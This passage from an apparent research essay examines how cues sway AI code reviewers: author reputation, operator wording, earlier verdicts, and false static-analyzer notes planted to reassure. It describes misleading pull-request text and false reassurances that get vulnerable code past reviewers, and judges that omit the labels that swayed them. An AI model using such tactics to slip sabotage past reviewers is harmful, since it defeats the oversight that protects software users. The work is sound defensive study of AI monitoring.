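A milder option is to leave the text in place and tell the reviewer to disregard it. This is easier than removing the text, but the text can still sway the model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) gives two such instructions. One tells the model to base its assessment solely on the logic of the code. The other adds that the title, description and comments come from whoever submitted the code and may be inaccurate or hostile. In the earlier version of their paper, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot a similar instruction, and it then caught all 12 vulnerabilities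 that it had previously accepted or been unsure about. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment with misleading code comments in which separating the code from the comments protected reviewers better than telling them to be distrustful.

### What the reviewer needs to know

Pull requests have descriptions because code shows what a change does but often not why it was made. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analyzed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects and surveyed 64 developers. The surveyed developers considered the purpose of a change and an explanation of the code important in most pull requests. Developers also wrote descriptions more often for complex changes, so removing them would hurt review most where the code is hardest to follow. But an earlier study they cite found that 34% of pull requests had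 no description, so many reviewers already work without one.

AI reviewers seem to need this information too. Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash whether 492 short Python programs were correct. When given a description of the problem each program should solve, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 63.9%. Without the description, both were right less often (55.6% for Gemini) and approved faulty code more often. These are old models and small exercises, but the reason for the result should still apply. A function that adds two numbers correctly is wrong if the task was to multiply them, and a reviewer can't detect that error without knowing the task.

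The same seems to hold for real projects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, built a test from 67,910 code changes in 90 popular projects. Across eight models, the text of the pull request and the issue behind it (the original bug report or feature request) often improved reviews more than the surrounding code did. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a model's review is bound to be superficial without such text, but this is the motivation for a benchmark, not a measured result.

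However, giving a reviewer more material does not always help. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight frontier models reviewed 350 pull requests, and their reviews were worse when they were given information about the surrounding code than when they saw only the changed lines. According to the paper, this was probably because the models could not reliably tell changed lines from unchanged ones. The experiment added code rather than descriptions, but it is still a reason to doubt that a reviewer with less to read necessarily does a worse job.

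Removing the description has a less obvious drawback when the reviewer is looking for sabotage, because a false description is evidence against its author. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) treats mismatches between a description and its code as a problem worth detecting in its own right. Such mismatches exposed some of the crude attempts in Alexopoulos and colleagues' second experiment, when the reviewer noticed that a supposed security improvement made the project less secure.

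A reviewer given only the code of the invented export function can still report the hard-coded header value, but it is not told that the author promised no change in behavior. Removing the description may therefore make a reviewer better at finding vulnerabilities and worse at recognizing sabotage.

A project could avoid some of this by reviewing each change twice. The first reviewer would see the code without any of the author's text and record its concerns. The second would also read the description and check whether the code does what it promises, but could not withdraw the first reviewer's concerns. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would cost roughly twice as much. It would also send people every false alarm that an honest explanation would have settled, and there could be many if the reviewers flagged code as readily as those in the first experiment.

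## The author's reputation, the wording of the task and earlier verdicts

An AI reviewer may learn who wrote the code, what its operator wants from the review, and the result of an earlier check. *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, by Asif Shahriar and colleagues, tested the effect of each cue while keeping the code the same. Only the author's identity is directly relevant to interpretive charity, because the other two cues give no information about who wrote the code or why.

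### Six pairs of prompts

The team gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public test set, along with 435 harmless counterparts. Each counterpart is the patched version of a vulnerable function, according to *AEGIS* (2026), which tests a vulnerability detector on the same set. The team also used 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples, all vulnerable, so these can show a change in the detection rate but not in the false-alarm rate. The flaws were documented bugs from public datasets rather than deliberate sabotage.

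Under the neutral prompt, the model reviewed the code, decided whether it was safe or vulnerable, and gave a location and an explanation of at most ten words. The other prompts each added a reassuring or an alarming cue.

| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security expertise | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer, fresh out of university |
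| Author's general record | A long-time contributor with thousands of accepted patches that made the code faster | A first-time contributor whose earlier patch to another project failed review because it was inefficient |
| Stakes of the task | Clearing safe code prevents delays from false alarms | Missing a flaw can lead to a damaging breach |
| Goal of the task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines |
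| Explicit earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable |
| Implicit earlier verdict | The code passed its pre-merge security checks | The code did not pass them |

### Differences between the models

The team measured susceptibility as the absolute difference in detection rate between the reassuring and alarming versions, divided by the model's neutral detection rate. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for the author's reputation, the cue most closely tied to charity.

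Dividing by the neutral rate makes models that flag few functions look more susceptible. DeepSeek V3.1 detected only 32.6% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under the neutral prompt, so its 17-point difference between the expert and the junior developer becomes 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.7%, so its 20-point difference between the two statements about stakes becomes 22%. The table below gives the differences in percentage points for four of the six pairs. A positive number means the model detected more flaws under the alarming version.

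| Model | Junior vs. expert | Breach vs. delays | Find violations vs. verify compliance | Marked vulnerable vs. marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +15.0 | +9.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +29.7 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +22.0 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +30.4 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | +26.0 | −9.4 |
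| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | +11.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +16.9 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 |

The wording of the task affected every model in the expected direction. The author's reputation had roughly six times as much effect on the five open models, which anyone can download, as on the three commercial ones.

### Trust in experts, distrust of beginners

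If a model detects fewer flaws when the supposed author is an expert than when it is a junior developer, it may trust the expert, distrust the junior developer, or both. Comparing each result with the neutral prompt, which names no author, helps to separate these explanations. Mistral detected 81.6% of the flaws under the neutral prompt, 64.1% with the expert as the supposed author, and 87.6% with the junior developer. Three-quarters of the difference therefore came from trust in the expert. Naming the expert also lowered the detection rates of both LLaMA models and DeepSeek by 7 to 14 points, while naming the junior developer raised them by only 3 to 5.

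This looks like interpretive charity, since the models passed code under an expert's name that they would otherwise have flagged. It also suggests that they treated an unnamed author much like a beginner, and eased their scrutiny only when they had a reason to. That differs from Levine's truth-default, in which people start out trusting others without needing a reason.

Qwen does not fit. Its detection rate rose by 5 points for the expert and by 27 for the junior developer.

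The authors' general records produced a different pattern. LLaMA 3.3 detected 39% of the flaws when the author was the prolific contributor, 52% under the neutral prompt, and 85% when the author was the newcomer with the inefficient patch. Distrust changed the detection rate more than trust did, by 33 percentage points compared with 13. A past failure may trigger suspicion in a way that inexperience alone does not, but the newcomer's description combined the two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

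Claude's difference was near zero, but some of its verdicts changed in each direction. It passed 12 vulnerable functions under the expert's name that it flagged under the junior developer's, and did the reverse with 15 others. The team concludes that two opposing effects canceled out. Chance would also produce some changes in both directions, and in repeated runs on part of the test set Claude's difference was not statistically significant. The Java results are better evidence that the expert's name can make Claude warier, because it detected 70.8% of the Java flaws under the expert's name and 61.0% under the junior developer's.

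GPT 5.2 also flagged more code when it was attributed to the expert. It flagged 23 vulnerable C and C++ functions only under the expert's name, and five only under the junior developer's. The team suggests that the mention of a security expert led GPT to analyze the code more carefully. But its detection rate rose 3.9 points above neutral while its false-alarm rate rose 4.3, which more careful analysis should not produce.

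GPT's explanations don't show much extra care either. The team examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT flagged under the expert's name but had passed under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name. GPT identified the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more, and was wrong about the other five. In one case, a file with duplicate names could crash the program, but GPT instead reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory the program no longer holds). The code contained no such pointer.

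GPT's explanation of that verdict did not mention the expert. This omission seems typical of AI judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels such as "expert" and "human" changed judges' verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned the labels in their stated reasons. A reviewer's comments are therefore a poor guide to whether the author's name influenced its verdict.

These results are relevant to the Todoist breach, where the malicious changes came from a trusted developer's account. Using that account could have helped the attacker considerably if Todoist's reviewer ran on a model that responds to reputation as Mistral or DeepSeek does, but it probably would have made little difference with a model like GPT 5.2. The results can't show which happened, because Todoist used a mix of models and all eight models in this experiment have newer successors.

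### What the operator asks for

The statement in the task prompt that clearing safe code prevents delays lowered detection by an average of 25.4 points relative to the neutral prompt. LLaMA 3.3's detection rate fell from 52.2% to 10.6%. The warning about breaches changed the average by only 0.2 points, probably because looking for vulnerabilities already implies that missing one would be bad.

With the secure coding guidelines, asking models to verify compliance lowered detection by 3.5 points on average, while asking them to identify violations raised it by 16.1. This supports the view that Todoist's prompt mattered.

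Neither pair mentions the author, so a reviewer that becomes more lenient may just be following its operator's priorities. If the operator says that false alarms cause delays, it is reasonable for the reviewer to raise its threshold, but such a mild remark may not justify losing a quarter of all possible detections. Operators often want fewer false positives, and they may not realize how many real flaws a reviewer can miss because of a sentence like this.

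### Following an earlier verdict

Six of the eight models flagged more flaws when an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it had marked the code safe. Telling Claude that the code was "safe" lowered detection by 12 points relative to neutral, while telling it that the code had passed its checks lowered detection by only 2. Four other models showed broadly the same pattern. Across these five models, the explicit "safe" verdict lowered detection by an average of 11.1 points, and the implicit verdict of passed checks lowered it by 4.1. Alarming verdicts had about the same effect whether explicit or implicit, roughly 8 points.

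GPT 5.2 showed the opposite effect. Its detection rate was 9 points lower when it was told that an analysis had marked the code vulnerable than under the neutral prompt, while the "safe" verdict barely affected it. Mistral's judgments followed the implicit verdicts but not the explicit ones. The team could not explain these reversals, which make it risky to assume that an alarming cue always makes a reviewer more alert.

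Other research on AI judges found a weaker effect in code review. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after showing them a low score, picked at random, from a supposed earlier evaluation. Seeing it lowered the judges' scores by about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. The study used only five code-review texts, and scoring quality is a different task from deciding whether a flaw exists, so the two results do not really conflict. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor telling the judge to disregard the earlier score reduced the total effect on scores.

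### Detection and false alarms rise together

The prompt raises detection by 16 points, but its false alarms make it less useful than that gain suggests. The next table compares the neutral prompt with the request to find violations on the C and C++ pairs. A few of the false-alarm rates are not legible in the published results but can be inferred from them.

| Model | Neutral: detection | Neutral: false alarms | Find violations: detection | Find violations: false alarms |
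|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2% | 49.4% | 68.1% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3% | 38.2% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% | 83.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 86.0% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 63.5% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 94.2% |
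| Average | 69.0% | 64.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

False alarms rose by 19.9 points on average, more than detection did. With the new wording, a typical model caught about 70 more of the 435 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 86 more of the 435 patched ones.

The team checked whether this was true in general by testing eight models on six pairs of prompts, which gave 48 comparisons. For each, it subtracted the detection rate under the reassuring version from the rate under the alarming version, and did the same for false alarms. It then fitted a straight line through the 48 points. The slope was 0.994, so a detection gap 10 percentage points wider typically came with a false-alarm gap about 9.9 percentage points wider. The correlation was 0.965, so the points lay close to the line.

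According to the team, the cues make a model more or less willing to call code vulnerable but no better at telling which code is. The share of correct flags stayed near 50% throughout. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so flagging at random would have scored about the same.

That last comparison is limited because most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of function apart even under the neutral prompt, where the average detection rate was only about four points above the average false-alarm rate. A reviewer that guesses flags both kinds at the same rate, so any cue that makes it flag more raises both rates equally.

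A capable reviewer would behave differently. Psychologists measure discrimination with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means guessing. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and detects 50% of flaws with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If it lowers its threshold but keeps the same d′, it might detect 84% with a false-alarm rate of 16%. Detection would rise by 34 points and false alarms by 14. The one-for-one trade-off in the experiment therefore partly reflects how poorly the models did. Their average rates under the neutral prompt correspond to a d′ of about 0.1, or an AUROC of about 0.53.

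The pairs are hard for other models too. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), the tested models judged both functions correctly in only 7% to 18% of PrimeVul's pairs. They did worse than the 25% expected from a coin toss for each function because they so often gave the same answer for both. But the same paper cites a multi-agent system that got 64% of the 435 pairs right by first working out what the code was supposed to do. Repeating the experiment with that system would be a much better test of whether the cues affect discrimination.

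Gemini and Claude discriminated best. Under the neutral prompt, Gemini's detection rate was nearly 12 points above its false-alarm rate, and Claude's was nearly 10 points above. When the prompt asked for violations, these differences shrank to about 2.5 points and less than 1. Some shrinkage is unavoidable when both rates approach 100%, but d′ also fell, from about 0.54 to 0.27 for Gemini and from 0.27 to 0.05 for Claude. With 435 functions of each kind, these drops could be due to chance. If they are real, asking for violations made both models worse at telling the two kinds of function apart, besides lowering their thresholds.

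Evidence from a different task suggests that wording mostly shifts the threshold, even when models discriminate well. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how well 13 models refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. They used eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, with priorities such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests. Average d′ ranged from about 2.2 to 2.5 across the kinds they compared, equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.95. Leaving aside the effects of other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in willingness to refuse but only 8% of the variation in discrimination. The choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in discrimination.

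Gupta and Tanwisuth tested some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but on only 28 to 30 requests each. Refusing a request is also easier than finding a subtle memory error. Still, their result makes it less likely that the volume-knob pattern is only a product of PrimeVul's difficulty. The pattern did not hold in the hotel-review experiment, where a hint about deception raised o3's detection rate by 16 points and barely changed its false-alarm rate.

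This suggests that a company choosing an AI reviewer will usually gain more from a better model than from a sterner prompt. A sterner prompt can still be worthwhile when missed flaws do much more harm than false alarms.

### Is a good reputation evidence?

One could object that a reviewer should consider who wrote the code, because experience predicts security flaws. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes. Changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable, although experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes.

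The team accepts that a junior author might justify closer inspection, but gives two reasons to think the models were biased. First, closer inspection of harmless code should not produce more false alarms, yet false alarms rose almost as much as detections. Second, when the code was attributed to an expert, some models stopped flagging the same flaws that they flagged when no author was named.

Neither reason is conclusive, because reputation can legitimately change a verdict without any closer inspection. Suppose a reviewer judges from the code alone that the odds of a flaw are one to two, a probability of 33%. It then learns that this author's changes have three times the usual odds of being flawed. The odds become three to two, or 60%, and a reviewer that flags anything above 50% now flags the function. It will also flag the author's harmless functions that look equally doubtful, so detections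 and false alarms both rise even though its reasoning is sound. An expert's good record lowers the odds, so the reviewer raises fewer false alarms but also misses more flawed code.

So equal changes in the two rates don't prove bias. The size of the change is more informative. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured this for a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He told the models what share of the texts came from AI and compared the change in their answers with the change the information justified. Raw models, which had learned only to predict text, reacted too little, while most versions trained further as assistants reacted too much. A model can therefore be right to use evidence and still give it too much weight.

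The same check isn't possible for the author labels in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, because the models gave only yes-or-no verdicts. It would require asking each model for a probability and comparing the label's effect with real differences between junior and senior authors.

The author's name had about twice as much effect on flaws that require careful reasoning, such as division by zero, as on flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice (17.0 points against 8.6). This difference is consistent with a sensible use of reputation, which should matter most where the code leaves room for doubt.

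Other results are harder to defend. Mistral became more lenient toward code labeled as an expert's, while GPT became more suspicious of it. The same fact about an author can't make the same code both safer and more dangerous, so at least one of the models was using the label badly. The invented flaws also suggest bias, since the expert label gave GPT no reason to report a nonexistent pointer. But the required format made the models give a location and an explanation, so they had to name some fault to justify a flag and couldn't answer "no definite flaw, but worth a second look."

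Human reviewers also judge identical code differently depending on who they are told wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, each attributed at random to an entry-level or a principal engineer. The reviewers rated code attributed to an entry-level engineer slightly less secure, less readable and lower in quality. They did not leave more comments on it, though, so the label affected their opinion of the code more than it affected what they found.

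Earlier research at Google found that senior engineers' changes had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance in review. Both better work and bias could contribute to that difference. By comparing the two sets of results, Butler and colleagues estimate that bias could account for about a third of it. They describe this as a rough illustration, since ratings in an experiment differ from resistance in real reviews. The estimate is compatible with both the objection and the team's reply, because an author's reputation can carry real information and still lead reviewers to rate code more highly than it deserves.

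All of this concerns honest mistakes. Experience makes a developer less likely to write a bug by accident, but it is weak evidence of whether they would plant one. A saboteur can also use an identity that reviewers trust. Jia Tan spent time becoming a maintainer of XZ Utils, and Todoist's attacker used a stolen login. Sometimes an attacker can simply put a false name on a change. Signing a change lets others verify who made it, but research that the team cites found that 95.4% of users do not sign theirs. In a simulated review system, the team showed that misleading material around a change could make one model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected, although the commercial models were much more resistant.

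A project can hide the author's name from the reviewer and lose little, since the reviewer can't learn what the code is for from the name. This would remove only the weakest of the three effects, and it would also hide useful warning signs, such as an account that has only ever edited documentation suddenly changing the login code. A separate check could look for such mismatches without counting a good record in the code's favor.

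## Reassurances and alarms from analysis tools

An AI reviewer can verify a claim such as "line 12 rejects negative numbers" by reading line 12, but it cannot tell from the code whether the programmer once worked at Project Zero or whether an earlier check really marked the code safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, ZhiHong Liu and Shuyao Gao used claims that can be verified from the code to test whether reviewers check reassuring claims as carefully as alarming ones. Most of the models they tested did not.

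### What a static analyzer does

A static analyzer is a program that examines code without running it. CodeQL, the scanner that GitHub's reviewer uses, turns a project into a database and searches it. It raises an alarm when it finds a dangerous pattern, such as a way for a user's text to reach a system command.

Many of these alarms are false, because tracking every value precisely through a large project would take too long. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that stores a user's text under one label and a fixed, harmless word under another, then runs a command containing the harmless word. CodeQL and a similar tool, Semgrep, warn that the user might control the command, because neither tracks which label the program reads. On a standard collection of Java test programs, at least one of four scanners flagged more than 92% of the harmless ones.

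An analyzer's reassurances can be wrong too, for instance a report that an earlier check keeps a number within safe limits. Some developers ask a language model to decide which alarms to dismiss, while others give it the analyzer's findings along with the other material for an ordinary review. Either way, the model has to decide how much to trust the tool.

### Six sets of notes

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyzer for C and C++ so that they would know which of its notes were true. Its "holds here" notes list the conditions that earlier checks guarantee for each risky operation in a function, and its "concern" notes list anything the function fails to guarantee. They ran it on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul, the test set in the previous section's experiment. Models then judged the functions after being given one of six sets of notes.

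| Notes shown to the model | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| Everything the analyzer reported, all true | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the patch concerned | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False reassurance: a missing check exists | 83, all vulnerable |
| False alarm: an existing check is missing | 97, all patched |

A "false alarm" here is a false note from the tool, not a mistaken verdict by the reviewer.

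The most informative comparison is between a false note and true notes about the same operation in the same function.

The main set had 187 pairs, and three more sets for later tests brought the total to 916. The study covered eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, counting one DeepSeek model twice because it ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. Together they carried out 16,572 audits. Showing a model all of the true tool notes raised its accuracy by only about two points.

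### One function, two false notes

One of the pairs comes from GPAC, an open-source media toolkit. The function uses a number, `pps_id`, to pick an entry from a table. In simplified form, the vulnerable version contains these lines:

```c
if (pps_id > 255)          // line 11
    return -1;             // line 12
pps = &avc->pps[pps_id];
```

The check rejects numbers that are too large but accepts negative ones, which make the program reach outside the table. *CVE-2021-30022* (2021), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, appears to describe the same flaw and lists a crash as the result. The patch changes the condition on line 11 to `(pps_id < 0) || (pps_id > 255)`.

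The true notes on the vulnerable version include a concern about the missing check for negative numbers. To create the false reassurance, Liu and Gao replaced this concern with a note that "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)", but line 12 contains only the `return`. To create the false alarm, they added the original concern to the notes on the patched version and deleted the note about the new check. The check on line 11 disproves that alarm.

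A reviewer could disprove either note by reading a line or two, but models across the study tended to handle them differently. When the note was an alarm, they typically looked at the operation, quoted the check that protected it, and concluded that the note "appears to be a false positive". When it was a reassurance, they more often repeated it as fact, with phrases such as "the static analysis notes confirm", and moved on to other code.

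### How the verdicts changed

The next table gives the results for the first four configurations. The V4 Pro results rest on fewer than 30 functions of each kind.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes | Vulnerable functions flagged: false reassurance | Patched functions cleared: true notes | Patched functions cleared: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
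| DeepSeek Flash (reasoning) | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (reasoning) | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With the false reassurance, DeepSeek Chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with the true notes, and caught one that it had missed. Of seven models tested later, four also detected significantly fewer flaws. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the largest drops, at 19 points each.

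False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They raised it by 12 points for DeepSeek Chat and 18 points for DeepSeek Flash, apparently because the alarm directed the model to the right operation, where it found the check. Most of these comparisons used only 67 patched functions, so they could have missed a small harmful effect.

The 19-point loss is the largest of eleven results, so it probably overstates the usual effect. When Liu and Gao pooled all the sets they had run each model on, false reassurances led to a loss of about 8 points for both DeepSeek Chat and Qwen Plus. They had not planned this analysis, but it used 290 vulnerable functions for DeepSeek Chat and 224 for Qwen Plus, compared with 83 in the main set.

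These figures use the true notes as a baseline, and the true notes on a vulnerable function include a concern that points to the flaw. Replacing that concern with a false reassurance therefore also removes a useful warning. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate was about 6 points higher with the relevant true notes than with no notes, though the difference was not statistically significant, so part of its 11-point loss may come from the missing warning. Testing notes that omit the concern without adding a false reassurance would help separate the two effects.

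The models' explanations are better evidence that they treated the two kinds of note differently. DeepSeek Chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false reassurance in 28%. For Kimi K3, the rates were 61% and 24%. Qwen Plus was an exception, disputing 36% of the alarms and 45% of the reassurances, but six of the seven later models followed the main pattern. These counts come from a phrase search, which missed some disputes. Two AI annotators labeled a sample of answers, and their labels imply that models rejected 70% to 81% of false alarms and 43% to 50% of false reassurances.

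### Allowing for a model's leaning

Some models flag nearly everything, which makes accuracy a poor guide to how much they defer to the notes. Qwen Plus called 77% of the functions vulnerable even with true notes. A model like that will catch most flaws whatever the notes contain, and a false alarm cannot make it flag many more functions. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved the verdicts toward its own claim, where P is the share of functions that received a given verdict:

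reassurance shift = P(safe, with false reassurance) − P(safe, with true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable, with false alarm) − P(vulnerable, with true notes)

asymmetry = reassurance shift − alarm shift

The reassurance shift uses vulnerable functions and the alarm shift uses patched ones. A model that followed both kinds of note equally would have an asymmetry of zero.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they needed new data to test it. They wrote down their hypothesis, models and analysis, then ran seven models they had not used before. On average, false reassurances moved the verdicts 11 points toward "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The unrounded shifts give a mean asymmetry of +0.16, with a 95% interval from +0.10 to +0.24. The asymmetry was positive for six of the seven models. No outsider recorded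 the date of the plan, so readers have to trust the researchers that they wrote it before running the models.

How readily a model flags functions still affects the measure. If a model already flags 90% of patched functions, a false alarm can raise that figure by only 10 points, whereas a false reassurance can lower its flag rate on vulnerable functions by much more. This could produce a positive asymmetry in a model that gives both kinds of note equal weight, but it cannot explain why false alarms made models flag fewer functions on average. Kimi K2.6 flagged 79% of functions with true notes, and neither kind of false note affected it much. This could mean that it assessed the code independently of the notes, or only that it flagged most functions.

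A positive asymmetry also doesn't prove that reassurances misled the reviewers. In the first four configurations, the mean asymmetry was +0.13, but false reassurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by only 3 points. The rest of the asymmetry came from alarms that backfired.

### Is this charity?

The cues in the previous section mostly made models more or less willing to flag code, whether or not it was vulnerable. Here, the models investigated claims that the code was vulnerable but often accepted claims that it was safe without checking them, much as a charitable reader would.

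A model can do this without being lenient overall. With no notes, DeepSeek Flash called 69% of the functions vulnerable. Yet it disputed 49% of the false alarms and only 14% of the false reassurances. Charity toward evidence is different from a high threshold for flagging, and counting flags would measure only the threshold.

But the notes came from a tool, and the models had no information about the author. The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's code, so a model that believed a reassurance was partly following its instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same sentence applied to the alarms, which the models disputed freely. Still, the wording may have encouraged the difference. The prompt described the "holds here" conditions as guaranteed, but a concern only as something that this function did not ensure, and the tool had not analyzed the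 code that calls the function. A model could therefore suppose that other code made up for the missing check.

Another possibility is that false reassurances are harder to disprove. To refute an alarm, the model has to find a check in the code, but to refute a reassurance it has to show that the check is missing. Liu and Gao tested this by asking DeepSeek Chat, in a separate step, to compare every claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. Since the model could disprove most reassurances when asked, it had often not looked in the original audits. Difficulty may still explain some of the gap, because among 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

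The same test may have produced the study's clearest sign of charity. DeepSeek Chat wrongly refuted 45% of the true concerns about the code, compared with 2% of the true reassurances.

Models sometimes notice a problem and excuse it, which is different from not looking. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) observed this in arithmetic in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They altered the results that a code-running tool returned to 14 models, and the models gave the wrong number as their answer 35.5% of the time on average. When two Qwen models gave the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and included the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the calculation and web-search tasks, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content.

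A claim may not need a tool's authority to be believed. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to look up the color code for an invented item and gave it one false record. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the record came as a tool result, and in all 60 when it came as ordinary text. Believing the record was fairly reasonable, since the model had nothing to check it against. In an earlier run with a separate checking tool, the model used the tool every time and never adopted a false code.

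As in the previous section, the bugs were honest errors. Most of the functions were no longer than 150 lines, and the models judged each one without seeing the rest of its project. Liu and Gao also made their false notes easy to refute. A real saboteur might write code that misleads the analyzer more subtly, and more reviewers could then accept the false reassurance.

### When the alarm is true

Doubting alarms helped the models in this experiment because the planted alarms were false. In ordinary use some alarms are true, and doubting them can lead a model to miss a flaw. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, collected 200 alarms about Android device drivers, 40 of which pointed to confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision about which alarms to dismiss, it dismissed 11 to 18 of those 40, depending on the method.

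One of the bugs shows how a plausible reason to dismiss an alarm can be wrong. A loop can write past the end of a 16-entry table, but the alarm looks false because the code rejects any value above 16 just before the loop. The program checks the value as a 64-bit number and then truncates it to 32 bits, so a very large negative number can pass the check and become 17. An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both overlooked the bug.

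The check exists, as it does in the GPAC function, but it doesn't cover the dangerous case. A reviewer looking for a reason to dismiss an alarm may find a check like this and stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar mistake outside code review. Some AI agents called a verification tool that checked only the timing of some evidence. Its approval was correct about the timing, but the agents took it to mean that the evidence was sound, even though the locations involved made the evidence physically impossible.

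### Remedies that failed, and one that helped

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each one changed DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false reassurances, compared with the plain notes.

| Change | Functions used | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 points, not significant |
| Reword reassurances as claims to verify | Main set | +18 points |
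| The same rewording, tested again | New functions | +8 points, not significant |
| Print each line that a note cites | Main set | No effect |
| Remove all reassurances | Main set | No effect |
| Check claims separately and withhold refuted ones | Development set | +6 points |
| Check claims separately and show refuted ones | Development set | +13 points |
| The same separate check, tested again | New functions | +12 points |
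| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | Development set | +5 points |
| Combine an early judgment with the separate check | Development set | +6 points |

After Liu and Gao reworded the reassurances, the model caught 16 vulnerable functions it had missed before and missed only one it had caught. On new functions, it gained ten and lost five, which could easily be chance. Luck probably inflated the first result, because Liu and Gao had picked the best of four remedies using the same functions on which they measured its success. False reassurances also did somewhat less damage on the new functions, so there were fewer missed vulnerabilities to recover.

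Of the methods that failed, printing the cited lines is the most revealing. In the GPAC example, it would put "line 12 is: return -1;" next to the claim that line 12 contains a check. The contradiction was visible, but the model didn't use it.

Removing all the reassurances did not restore detection either. This could mean that the missing warning caused much of the drop in detection. But removing true reassurances lowered the model's performance by 10 points in a separate comparison, and a similar loss here may have offset the benefit of removing the false ones.

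The remedy that held up checks the tool's claims in a separate request before the review. The model receives the function and a list of the claims, and marks each one as confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the code that decides it. The reviewer then sees the remaining notes and a list of the refuted claims. On 300 new pairs, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, this raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false reassurances from 54% to 66%. Its accuracy with true notes did not change. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141.

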